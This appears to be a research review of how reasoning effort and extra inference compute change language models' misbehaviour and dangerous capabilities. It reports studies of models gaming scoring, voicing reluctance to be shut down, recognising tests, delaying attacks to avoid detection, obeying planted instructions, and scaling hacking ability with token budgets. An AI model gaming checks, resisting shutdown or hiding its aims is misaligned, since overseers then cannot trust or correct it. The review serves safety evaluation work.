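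*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts less weight on training choices. It found that frontier models earned high visible scores but did poorly on hidden safety objectives, even without training on those tasks, and attributes this to capable models optimising flawed measures of success. The two accounts are compatible, since the models may have brought habits from training on many other tasks.

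Lowering a model's reasoning effort does not remove the effects of its RL training. This is a problem when a newer model at low effort is used as a stand-in for an older one that had little such training. The newer model may match the older one's test score and still game its tasks far more often. The Claude models' high rate of gaming without reasoning is consistent with this.

### Deliberation and honest advice

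Results on honesty point the other way. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas in which the honest option leaves you worse off. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models had to choose between the honest and dishonest options, either immediately or after deliberating for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

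Without deliberation, the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, though less often as honesty meant a greater loss. Deliberation made them more honest, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. The pattern held for several sizes of open-weight models and for Gemini 3 Flash, which Yuan and colleagues ran at low, medium and high reasoning. In comparable experiments, people tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

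The text of the deliberation only partly supports the explanation that the model argues itself into honesty. Yuan and colleagues cut off any explicit decision from a deliberation and asked another model to predict the choice from the rest. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and 53% when it was dishonest, barely better than chance. Many of the deliberations that ended in dishonest advice read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

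Yuan and colleagues propose that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the network's internal activity, dishonest choices flipped far more often. On this view, long deliberation perturbs the model's internal state, and the model tends to settle on honesty because more of its possible states are honest.

Part of that difference could arise without any such geometry. If a model picked honesty at random 80% of the time on every dilemma, a second draw would flip 80% of its dishonest choices and 20% of its honest ones. Yuan and colleagues found stronger evidence when they checked the model's leaning after each sentence, using equal numbers of deliberations that switched towards honesty and away from it. Honest stretches lasted longer than dishonest ones, even in deliberations that ended in a dishonest choice.

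If the instability account is right, low effort would make a model look less honest than it is at full effort, for reasons unrelated to a weaker model's motives. Deliberation also helped different models on different dilemmas. For any two models, an average of only 17% of the dilemmas where deliberation made at least one model's recommendation honest were dilemmas where it did so for both. A strong model at low effort would therefore poorly predict which situations lead another model to recommend a lie.

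### Reluctance to be turned off

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In their simplest example, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got this wrong more often when they reasoned for longer, because they kept returning to the irrelevant percentage.

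The same study, published by Anthropic, included questions about survival. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the question and say it had no sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often said it was reluctant to lose the chance to help people.

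Most of the other models stayed stable on the safety questions, so the finding is about one model. The questions also measured only what the model said, and its answers had no consequences. A longer answer to a question about the model's own feelings leaves more room to describe them elaborately, and the fruit example shows that long reasoning can give too much weight to whatever the prompt makes prominent. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the whole range of reasoning lengths, which is good advice whatever caused the drop.

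### Why the results disagree

| Study | What counted as misbehaviour | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Scoring well by unintended means | More on average, in all six models |
| *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* | Editing code that had no fault | No clear change |
| Yuan and colleagues | Recommending the dishonest option | Less |
| Gema and colleagues | Expressing unwillingness to be turned off | More in Claude Sonnet 4, little change in most models |

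These studies measure what a model does, what it recommends and what it says about itself, and a model can be consistent in one of these but not in another. For example, a model that advises someone to credit a teammate might still invent a summary when a program will score it.

The tasks also differ in what the model needs reasoning for. A moral dilemma states both options, so reasoning can only help the model weigh them. In the data-entry setting, the model first has to discover that a made-up answer would pass. More reasoning should therefore increase misbehaviour where the model must find the opportunity, and have less effect or reduce misbehaviour where the opportunity is obvious. If this explanation is right, effort should matter less in the two multiple-choice gaming settings than in the ones with tools. It doesn't account for the sales setting, where the Claude models reacted to effort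 in the opposite way from o3.

Differences in training may also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Most of the open-weight models in the honesty study had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, so they deliberated because they were prompted to. The gaming study used frontier models trained with RL to reason towards a high score.

Reasoning can clearly protect one model from an attack and give no visible protection to another from the same developer. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports how often an automated attacker got coding agents to obey instructions planted in the material they read. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in 19% of attempts with reasoning and 40% without, while Claude Opus 5 obeyed in 91% with reasoning and 85% without. An older model answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5 when a safety filter stepped in, so the Opus 5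 results don't come from that model alone. The test also measures whether a model can be fooled, which is different from whether it misbehaves on its own account.

The card also corrects an error in earlier cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used reasoning, because a new default switched it on. Any comparison across effort levels should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

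### Scattered errors or a consistent aim

Repeating the same test many times can help to tell a stable goal from mere unreliability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled at least 30 answers per question in most of their experiments and split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which comes from its average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. It is 0 for a model that picks the same wrong option every time and close to 1 for a model whose errors follow no pattern. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have a low score.

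Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted, on science questions, software problems and questions about safety. Difficulty explains some of this, because models reason longer about harder questions. But when they compared runs on the same question, the longer runs were still much less consistent, with about the same accuracy as the shorter ones.

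Giving models a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a bigger budget probably leaves more room to backtrack and correct mistakes. Researchers therefore can't learn what an effort setting would do by sorting ordinary runs by length, because a run that happens to be short is not the same as a run at low effort.

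Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden aim. This applies to tasks with a clear right answer, where they saw no meaningful flaw in what training had rewarded. Where the reward is flawed, they worry that consistent errors would dominate as models improve. Specification gaming is one such error. Their method also cannot detect a model that is waiting to pursue a hidden aim, because it makes no errors to analyse while it waits.

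How consistently a model misbehaves across repeated runs of a scenario could help show whether the cause is a habit or a plan. If the model commits the same bad act in nearly every run at every effort level, the cause is likely a habit. If the act becomes both more frequent and more uniform as effort rises, that suggests a plan the model reaches more reliably when it can reason for longer.

### Recognising a test

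A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so reasoning effort could affect misbehaviour partly by changing the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a "thinking" variant, which reasons at length, with an "instruct" variant, which doesn't, for each of three open-weight models. Each variant judged 240 prompts, half in the style of AI researchers and half in the style of ordinary users. The instructions described the session as normal use by a real person.

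The thinking variants were more likely than the instruct variants to conclude that they were in a test, by 9.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 30.8 points for Qwen3-80B, with Kimi K2 in between. They treated features such as "textbook comprehensiveness" as signs of a test, while the instruct variants treated them as plausible in real use. The two variants of each model also differ in training, so the gap cannot show the effect of lowering reasoning effort in a single model.

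It is also unclear whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. The usual worry is that the model will behave better, but Baek and colleagues argue that some models misbehave because they detect that researchers are looking for something interesting. If so, more reasoning could increase misbehaviour in tests by helping models recognise them, without changing how the models behave in real use.

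In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out that counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested gives only a lower bound on its awareness, whatever the effort level. For something closer to an upper bound, they show the model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test transcript half the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, although it almost never mentioned being tested during the tests.

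A model writes less at low effort, so the lower bound will tend to fall even if the model recognises just as many tests. Repeating the comparison of transcripts at each effort level would be a better measure.

The awareness results that developers highlight in recent system cards compare models and stages of training, not effort levels. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of evaluation than in earlier models. The Fable 5.1 card breaks down a related measure, grader awareness, which counts how often a model reasons about how its work will be scored when the prompt mentions no grader. At the start of RL, this happened in most of the longer coding episodes. It was more common in long episodes than short ones and changed little during training. By the end, the rate in environments that train for alignment was about 5%.

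Of these, the split by episode length comes closest to a split by effort, but long episodes also tend to involve harder tasks. Grader awareness is also hard to distinguish from evaluation awareness. In reasoning that OpenAI published, a model working on a test about falsified logs speculates in detail about how the scoring works and refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

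### Waiting for a better moment

Little direct evidence exists on whether reasoning effort affects a model's patience. The closest comes from *Lies We Can See* (2026), in which AI models play a game with a secret impostor who has to kill the other players without being caught. When GPT-5-mini played the impostor with higher reasoning effort, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. Its written plans show that it lost more often because it kept putting off attacks until no one would see them, which gave the other players time to finish their missions. Only two of its five wins involved a killing, and it won the other three by lasting until time ran out.

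In this game, the model needed reasoning to wait, and it played more boldly with less of it. This may not show that low effort would also make a model act openly on a hidden goal, which would help researchers looking for a phase when models are deceptive but still weak. The prompt assigned the model its role, so it had no reason to hide its goal from the experimenters. Its bolder play also won more often, which is not much like the clumsy failure a real weak deceiver would produce. And a model could learn in training to hold back, and that habit would persist at low effort.

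More reasoning does not reliably make a model better at concealment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that success at covert side tasks stayed low overall and fell to zero for an earlier model at maximum reasoning effort.

A cleaner experiment would use a model with a hidden goal that researchers had trained into it. They could independently vary the model's reasoning effort and the evidence it sees about its chance of getting away with misbehaviour. Habitual misbehaviour would appear at every effort level whatever the odds, while planned misbehaviour would require reasoning effort. If the model misbehaves only when the odds look good, even with very little reasoning, then its good behaviour at low effort is almost no evidence of how a weaker model, less able to judge its chances, would behave.

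## How far more inference compute can substitute for a stronger model

A strong model given less inference compute imperfectly approximates a weaker one. Researchers can also give an existing model much more inference compute to try to match a model that no one has trained yet. This would let them study the next generation's abilities in advance, but only if inference compute can substitute for extra training.

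### Curves of equal capability

Training compute and inference compute both raise a model's score, so different combinations of the two can give the same result. A curve of equal capability joins these combinations. On logarithmic axes, its middle stretch is roughly a straight line:

log *I* = *k* − *r* log *T*

Here *I* is the inference compute per task, *T* is the training compute, and *k* is a constant that depends on the score. The exchange rate *r* is the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 1/*F* as much compute needs *F*^*r* times as much inference compute to reach the same score.

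The curve that trades training compute against inference compute is L-shaped because it bends at both ends. With too little training, no amount of inference compute is enough. Past a certain point, more training stops reducing the inference compute needed, because a model needs some minimum of computation to answer.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such curves for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which trains a network by having it play against itself. Before each move, a network can search possible continuations, and Jones varied this search from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, so *r* was about 1.18. For any one network, playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as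 the search grew, so extra search eventually stopped helping.

Jones was surprised that training compute and search compute were so easy to exchange, since a search uses far less compute than a training run. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

A developer with many customers still does better to put extra compute into training, because training happens once and inference happens at every use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an example with *r* equal to 1, in which a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving customers. The developer could instead use 10 on each and offer the same quality with about a fifth of the total compute. Developers therefore have a reason to use a lot of compute on training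 and little on each answer. A tester who runs only a few hundred tasks can use far more compute per task than the developer could offer to every customer.

### Estimates of the exchange rate

A common rule of thumb is that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, which makes *r* 1.5. In the essay for Forethought, Toby Ord estimated that ten times the inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. On that estimate, matching 100 times the training would take between 100 and 10,000 times the inference, which puts the rule of thumb in the middle of the range. Ord cites Jones, but at the rate Jones measured, it would take only 15², or 225, times the inference.

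Ord's other source is a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Epoch AI summarises. It estimated how far each technique lets training compute and inference compute substitute for each other. The table shows the techniques that the analysis gave a figure for and that leave the model's weights unchanged.

| Technique | Most training compute it can replace | Inference compute this takes |
|---|---|---|
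| Tree search in games | about 40 times | about 40 times |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 10 times | about 28 times |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Only the last technique could replace 100 times the training compute by itself, and at its average rate that would take 10,000 times the inference. The rule of thumb therefore averages over very different cases. The analysis predates today's reasoning models and gave no figure for written reasoning. A later Epoch AI article, *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, puts the useful range of the exchange at "often a few orders of magnitude", with diminishing returns beyond it.

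More recent figures come from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a paper from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed international limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

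The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, but the article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The article's appendix confirms that the 1.4 comes from this same comparison, so the lower figure is the better one to use. If the lower rate held over two steps, replacing 100 times the training would take about 200 times the tokens, compared with about 630 at the published rate.

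An exchange rate of 1.16 is close to the one for Hex, but part of the match may be coincidence. Each group mixes models from different developers and years, so the models with more training compute may also have had better training methods. The training compute of most closed models is an outside estimate. Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as one standard rule recommends, a token from the smaller model takes about a third of the compute, so generating 14 times the tokens takes about 4.5 times the compute.

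OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each of these gains was measured between just two effort settings, but the larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks.

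The slopes suggest that more inference is least able to close the gap between a smaller and a larger model on the hardest tasks. If the larger model gains more from each additional token, the smaller one falls further behind as both budgets grow. Ruiloba Portilla instead concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks.

On some tasks, an older model can match a newer one by using more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) similarly found that a smaller model at higher effort could match a larger one at low effort by using more inference compute.

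How much inference compute can substitute for training also depends on the kind of training. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI considers this estimate shaky because it relies on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes, and better training methods can change how quickly performance improves with more training. Epoch AI adds that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference compute had made possible before.

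### Testing today's model to learn about the next

When the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, some people in AI safety proposed testing existing models with 100 times the inference compute to learn what future models trained with much more compute will be able to do. The extra inference compute would substitute for about 50 times more training compute at an exchange rate of 1.16, or about 20 times more at the rule-of-thumb rate of 1.5.

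The proposal is meant to make the discovery of dangerous abilities less sudden. Developers often check for these abilities by questioning a new model before it has had any safety training, so they may face a new danger and an untested model at once. With a preview, they would question a model they already know. They could ask it to design a biological weapon on paper, giving it 100 times the compute they intend to give its successor. If it fails, the successor should also fail at its ordinary budget. Supporters said this order of testing would be much safer, but did not call it a guarantee.

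More inference compute cannot always substitute for a stronger model. No inference budget would let GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, solve the American olympiad-qualifying problems that later models solve easily. Supporters of substitution replied that GPT-2 had never learned to reason in steps, and that a model of its size with such training might do far better. Critics answered that this would be a very different model, probably with much more training. Both sides can be right, because for these problems GPT-2 lies on the vertical part of the L, where extra inference compute cannot make up for a weaker model, while two neighbouring generations may both lie on the slope, where it can.

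The example also shows that a preview needs a realistic way of choosing answers. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made a few thousand random guesses per problem would "solve" most problems if someone with the answer key picked out the correct guesses.

Another objection rests on an analogy with people. If a capable person needs a month to solve a problem and a less capable person has failed at it for 20 years, another 20 years will probably not help. Supporters of substituting compute called this unfair, since gains from compute are logarithmic and going from 20 years to 40 is only one doubling. A fairer test would be whether someone who fails within 100 months could succeed within 10,000, but that is more than 800 years, so no one can run it. Still, the less capable person has already spent 240 times as long as the capable person needs.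 If such failures are common, 100 times the compute will often be too little. The analogy can't show how common they are, and capability curves for real models are better evidence.

The preview itself could also be dangerous, because a system that can do serious harm with 100 times the compute will have that ability during the test. Supporters pointed out that engineers often design dangerous things and check them in simulation before building them. Critics replied that buildings are predictable and bombs can be tested somewhere remote, while pathogens and capable AI systems are harder to contain. Asking the model only for a design reduces the risk when the danger comes from what people might build. It helps much less with hacking, because a realistic test requires the model to act, and a longer run gives it more chances to find a gap in the sandbox.

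Supporters have the weakest reply to the objection that a new method can break the trend. Even if better model designs improve performance only by a constant factor, as supporters thought they might, a design that makes compute 100 times more effective is an enormous jump when other gains are logarithmic. Existing trends then give a minimum for the next model's abilities but no maximum. Reasoning models broke the trend in this way. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that they gained as much on some benchmarks as ten times the training compute would have brought. A tester in early 2024 could have let an older model write much longer answers, but the model had not yet been trained to use the extra tokens well.

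Even a perfect preview would show only what the next model can do at an ordinary inference budget. It would not show what that model could do with 100 times the compute, which people can also give it. It also would not show how the model tends to behave.

### What newer generations add

Whether a preview works depends on how new models improve on old ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency, using their five main benchmarks and the set of short hacking tasks. A task was within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Reliability is how often the model solved the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needed for them.

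| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | Better | Better | Better |
| TerminalBench | Better | Better | Better |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Better | Better | Better |
| FrontierMath | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Better | Better | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Better | No clear change | Better |

Extra compute can make up for some of these differences much better than others. If the new model's only advantage is that it needs fewer tokens, giving the old model more tokens removes the difference entirely. Extra compute can also remove a difference in reliability when someone can check the answers. For example, if the old model solves a task in 20% of runs and the new one in 80%, eight independent attempts by the old model have an 83% chance of including at least one success.

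More inference compute has difficulty extending a model's reach, meaning the range of tasks it can solve at all. If an older model's chance of solving a task is close to zero, a hundred attempts may all fail. Newer models gained reach on all six benchmarks, and on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. This makes an older model with more compute less useful for previewing a newer one, because people most need advance warning about hard tasks that no model has solved yet.

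However, reach is measured within a token limit. On TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, every model was still improving at that limit, so more compute would probably have given the older models some of the reach they lacked. More compute seems less likely to help on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier while later models mostly kept improving. That comparison uses only twelve problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

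The same problem appears on a longer task, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack *The Last Ones*. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with up to 100 million tokens per run. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, apparently because it could not get past certain steps. Three later models were still improving at the limit. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off near the top because it had completed most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before Mythos Preview, but more tokens would not have made its curve match any later model's. The results cover one task with five runs per model, so they show that extra compute on an older model can fail to preview a newer model's performance, but not how often this happens.

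Researchers who want to use an older model to preview its successor should probably split the compute budget across separate attempts, since these help older models most. A single long run by an older model may therefore underestimate its successor in a way that separate attempts could correct. At the largest budget on FrontierMath, though, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

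A preview can also overstate the risk on particular tasks. AISI found that on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors did at their ordinary budget.

### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI's hacking results allow a larger token budget to be expressed as months of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

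AISI later raised the limit to 50 million tokens. For the best current models, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The number of doublings is

log₂(14/2) ≈ 2.8

and at 4.7 months per doubling, this is worth about 13 months of progress. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which works out at 12 months. On this reckoning, anyone willing to spend 20 times the tokens can see what ordinary budgets will deliver in a year.

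This makes neighbouring model generations look more interchangeable than they are, because the doubling time also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the larger one. The same 2.8 doublings then take about eight months when the newer models also get 50 million tokens.

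The steeper trend also means that older models gained less from a larger budget. Working backwards from today's horizons with these two doubling times gives rough figures for the best models of a year earlier:

| Best models | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A year earlier (calculated) | about 20 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| Now | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A year ago, using 20 times the tokens would have multiplied the horizon by about 2.4, equal to only six months of progress. A tester who used the 50-minute result to predict the following year's horizon would have underestimated it by more than half even for the small budget, and by a factor of 17 for the large one.

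These figures are approximate. AISI fitted the steeper trend to the past year and the 4.7-month doubling time to a longer period, so combining them assumes that the small-budget trend was steady. Leaving out any one model changes the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, AISI's estimate was 8 months, at which 2.8 doublings would take 22 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the 4.7-month trend, so the next 2.8 doublings may take less than 13 months.

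The 14-hour horizon is also longer than AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens. Estimates near the top of the range depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and harder tasks could move this one in either direction.

### Did earlier models foreshadow Claude Mythos Preview?

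Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. The model is a good test case for the preview argument because many people saw it as a sudden jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a different skill, and earlier models would probably have shown more of it with larger inference budgets.

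Across 21 organisations, the number of serious software flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Much of the rise may have come from spending rather than a jump in the ability to find flaws, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code. The startup AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

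More inference should substitute well for a stronger model when searching a program for flaws, because many runs can search different parts at once. Earlier models with a similar budget might have produced a good part of the spike, but they would also have produced more false alarms for people to sort through. Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit.

Exploit development was harder to predict. Earlier models could rarely use a flaw to run code of their choosing on a target, but Mythos Preview often can. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated attack, while every other model Epoch AI lists failed all ten.

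There were still signs that more progress was coming. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, a month before the announcement, AISI published results suggesting that models could do more than they showed under modest token limits. Opus 4.6 was among the models still improving on *The Last Ones* at 100 million tokens.

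By a rough calculation, a tester using Opus 4.6 to estimate Mythos Preview's abilities in advance would have had to look about nine months ahead, seven for the jump and two for the time between the releases. This assumes that Opus 4.6 was on Epoch AI's trend. Using 20 times the tokens would have been enough at the current rate, where it is worth 13 months, but not at the rate calculated for a year earlier, where it is worth six. The index and the time horizons measure different things, so this can't settle the question. A direct test would give Opus 4.6 steadily larger token budgets and check whether it ever solves each task that Mythos Preview solves with an ordinary budget.

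Part of the jump also came late in training. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 and that the version released in April was much stronger. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos fits the earlier trend given its larger size, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is itself a break in the trend. If so, a tester trying to preview Mythos would have had to guess how much larger the next model would be before knowing how much extra compute to use.

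## Whether a released model can be carried past a danger threshold

Extra compute can give researchers an early, imperfect look at a model's successor. Customers, criminals and governments can buy the same extra compute after the developer has finished testing. A model that the developer tested and judged safe enough to release may therefore be more capable than the developer measured.

### What counts as a crossing

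Let *S*(*b*, *a*) be the success rate of one model, with fixed weights, on a set of dangerous tasks when it has token budget *b* and scaffold *a*. Let θ be the success rate at which the developer would require stronger safeguards. The released model crosses the threshold if

*S*(*b*₀, *a*₀) < θ ≤ *S*(*b*₁, *a*₁)

Here *b*₀ and *a*₀ are the budget and scaffold in the developer's test, and *b*₁ and *a*₁ are the ones someone uses after release. Real thresholds usually rest on several tests and a good deal of judgement, but the logic is the same.

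A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, is a different problem because it removes a safeguard without adding an ability. Testers often switch safeguards off so that refusals don't hide what the model can do, and those tests already cover any ability a jailbreak could expose.

Further training doesn't count either, because it changes the weights, though this is easy to overlook when the model keeps the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview on *The Last Ones*, its simulated attack on a company network. The earlier one finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to rule out chance, but the later checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one could not. Any real improvement came from new weights, so it isn't evidence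 about the effect of larger budgets. Goemans and colleagues point out that future models that keep learning while people use them would make this distinction even harder to draw, since their weights would change after release without anyone deciding to retrain them.

### A threshold on the slope of the curve

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published evidence that ordinary test budgets had become too small for hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks, with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

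Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's versions of this task set contain between 70 and 96 tasks, so 8% is perhaps just six to eight, but these are among the harder tasks, which matter most for a danger threshold.

Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less. Many plateaued quickly because they lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failures, so tests with a modest budget estimated their capability fairly well. The risk that a model will cross a danger threshold after release therefore applies mostly to recent models.

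The extra compute was cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to almost $100 on a few of the hardest.

AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The numbers are hypothetical, but AISI's measured success rates do grow roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If this model's success rate does too, its slope is

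(30 − 5) / log₁₀(50/2) ≈ 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens

Suppose the threshold is 20%. The model reaches it at

2 million × 10^(15/17.9) ≈ 14 million tokens

A tester who stops at 10 million tokens measures 17.5% and reports that the model is below the threshold. A tester who stops at 2 million measures 5% and may think the model is far below it. Both measurements are correct, but neither shows that the model can cross the threshold for a few dollars.

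Testers can conclude little from how far a model scores below a danger threshold unless they also know how fast its score rises with reasoning compute. If the success rate rose by only 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute, a model would need fifteen such increases to get from 5% to 20%, which no one could pay for.

### What each success costs

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success to judge whether an attack is worth attempting:

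cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The table applies it to AISI's hypothetical model. It extends the straight line slightly below 2 million tokens and assumes that every run uses its whole budget.

| Budget per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | about 116 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
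| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 14 million | 20% | 70 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

With a very small budget, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so almost all the money is wasted. A larger budget lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Later it rises again, because a growing share of the runs still going will never succeed. The cost per success is lowest when the next million tokens spent on a run that hasn't yet succeeded are only as likely to produce a success as the average million tokens spent so far. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their difficult tasks.

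AISI recommends looking for the lowest point of this curve to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. This is sensible for estimating the cost of an attack but risky for testing against a threshold. In the table, the lowest cost comes at around 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. A tester who chose that budget would measure a success rate far below the 20% threshold.

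An attacker who can repeat short runs might not need a long one. Sixteen or seventeen runs of 3 million tokens use about as many tokens as one run of 50 million. If each short run had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long run. But repetition would not help if the 8% comes from a few easy targets, and the tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens suggest that some targets need long runs.

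### Simulated attacks on networks

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires many steps in the right order. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. The attack takes 32 steps on one range, *The Last Ones*, and 7 steps on the other, which simulates an industrial control system.

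Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The 59% must be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of the company attack with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about 16 with 100 million. That is roughly 60% more steps, but the extra steps make up only about 19% of the whole attack. Ten times the tokens therefore added about six steps, while eighteen months of new models added about eight, raising the average at 10 million tokens from 1.7 to 9.8.

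Folkerts and colleagues stress that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get the gain. Raising a token limit usually means changing one number, whereas building a good scaffold takes expertise.

The study's best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps, so more compute did not help everywhere.

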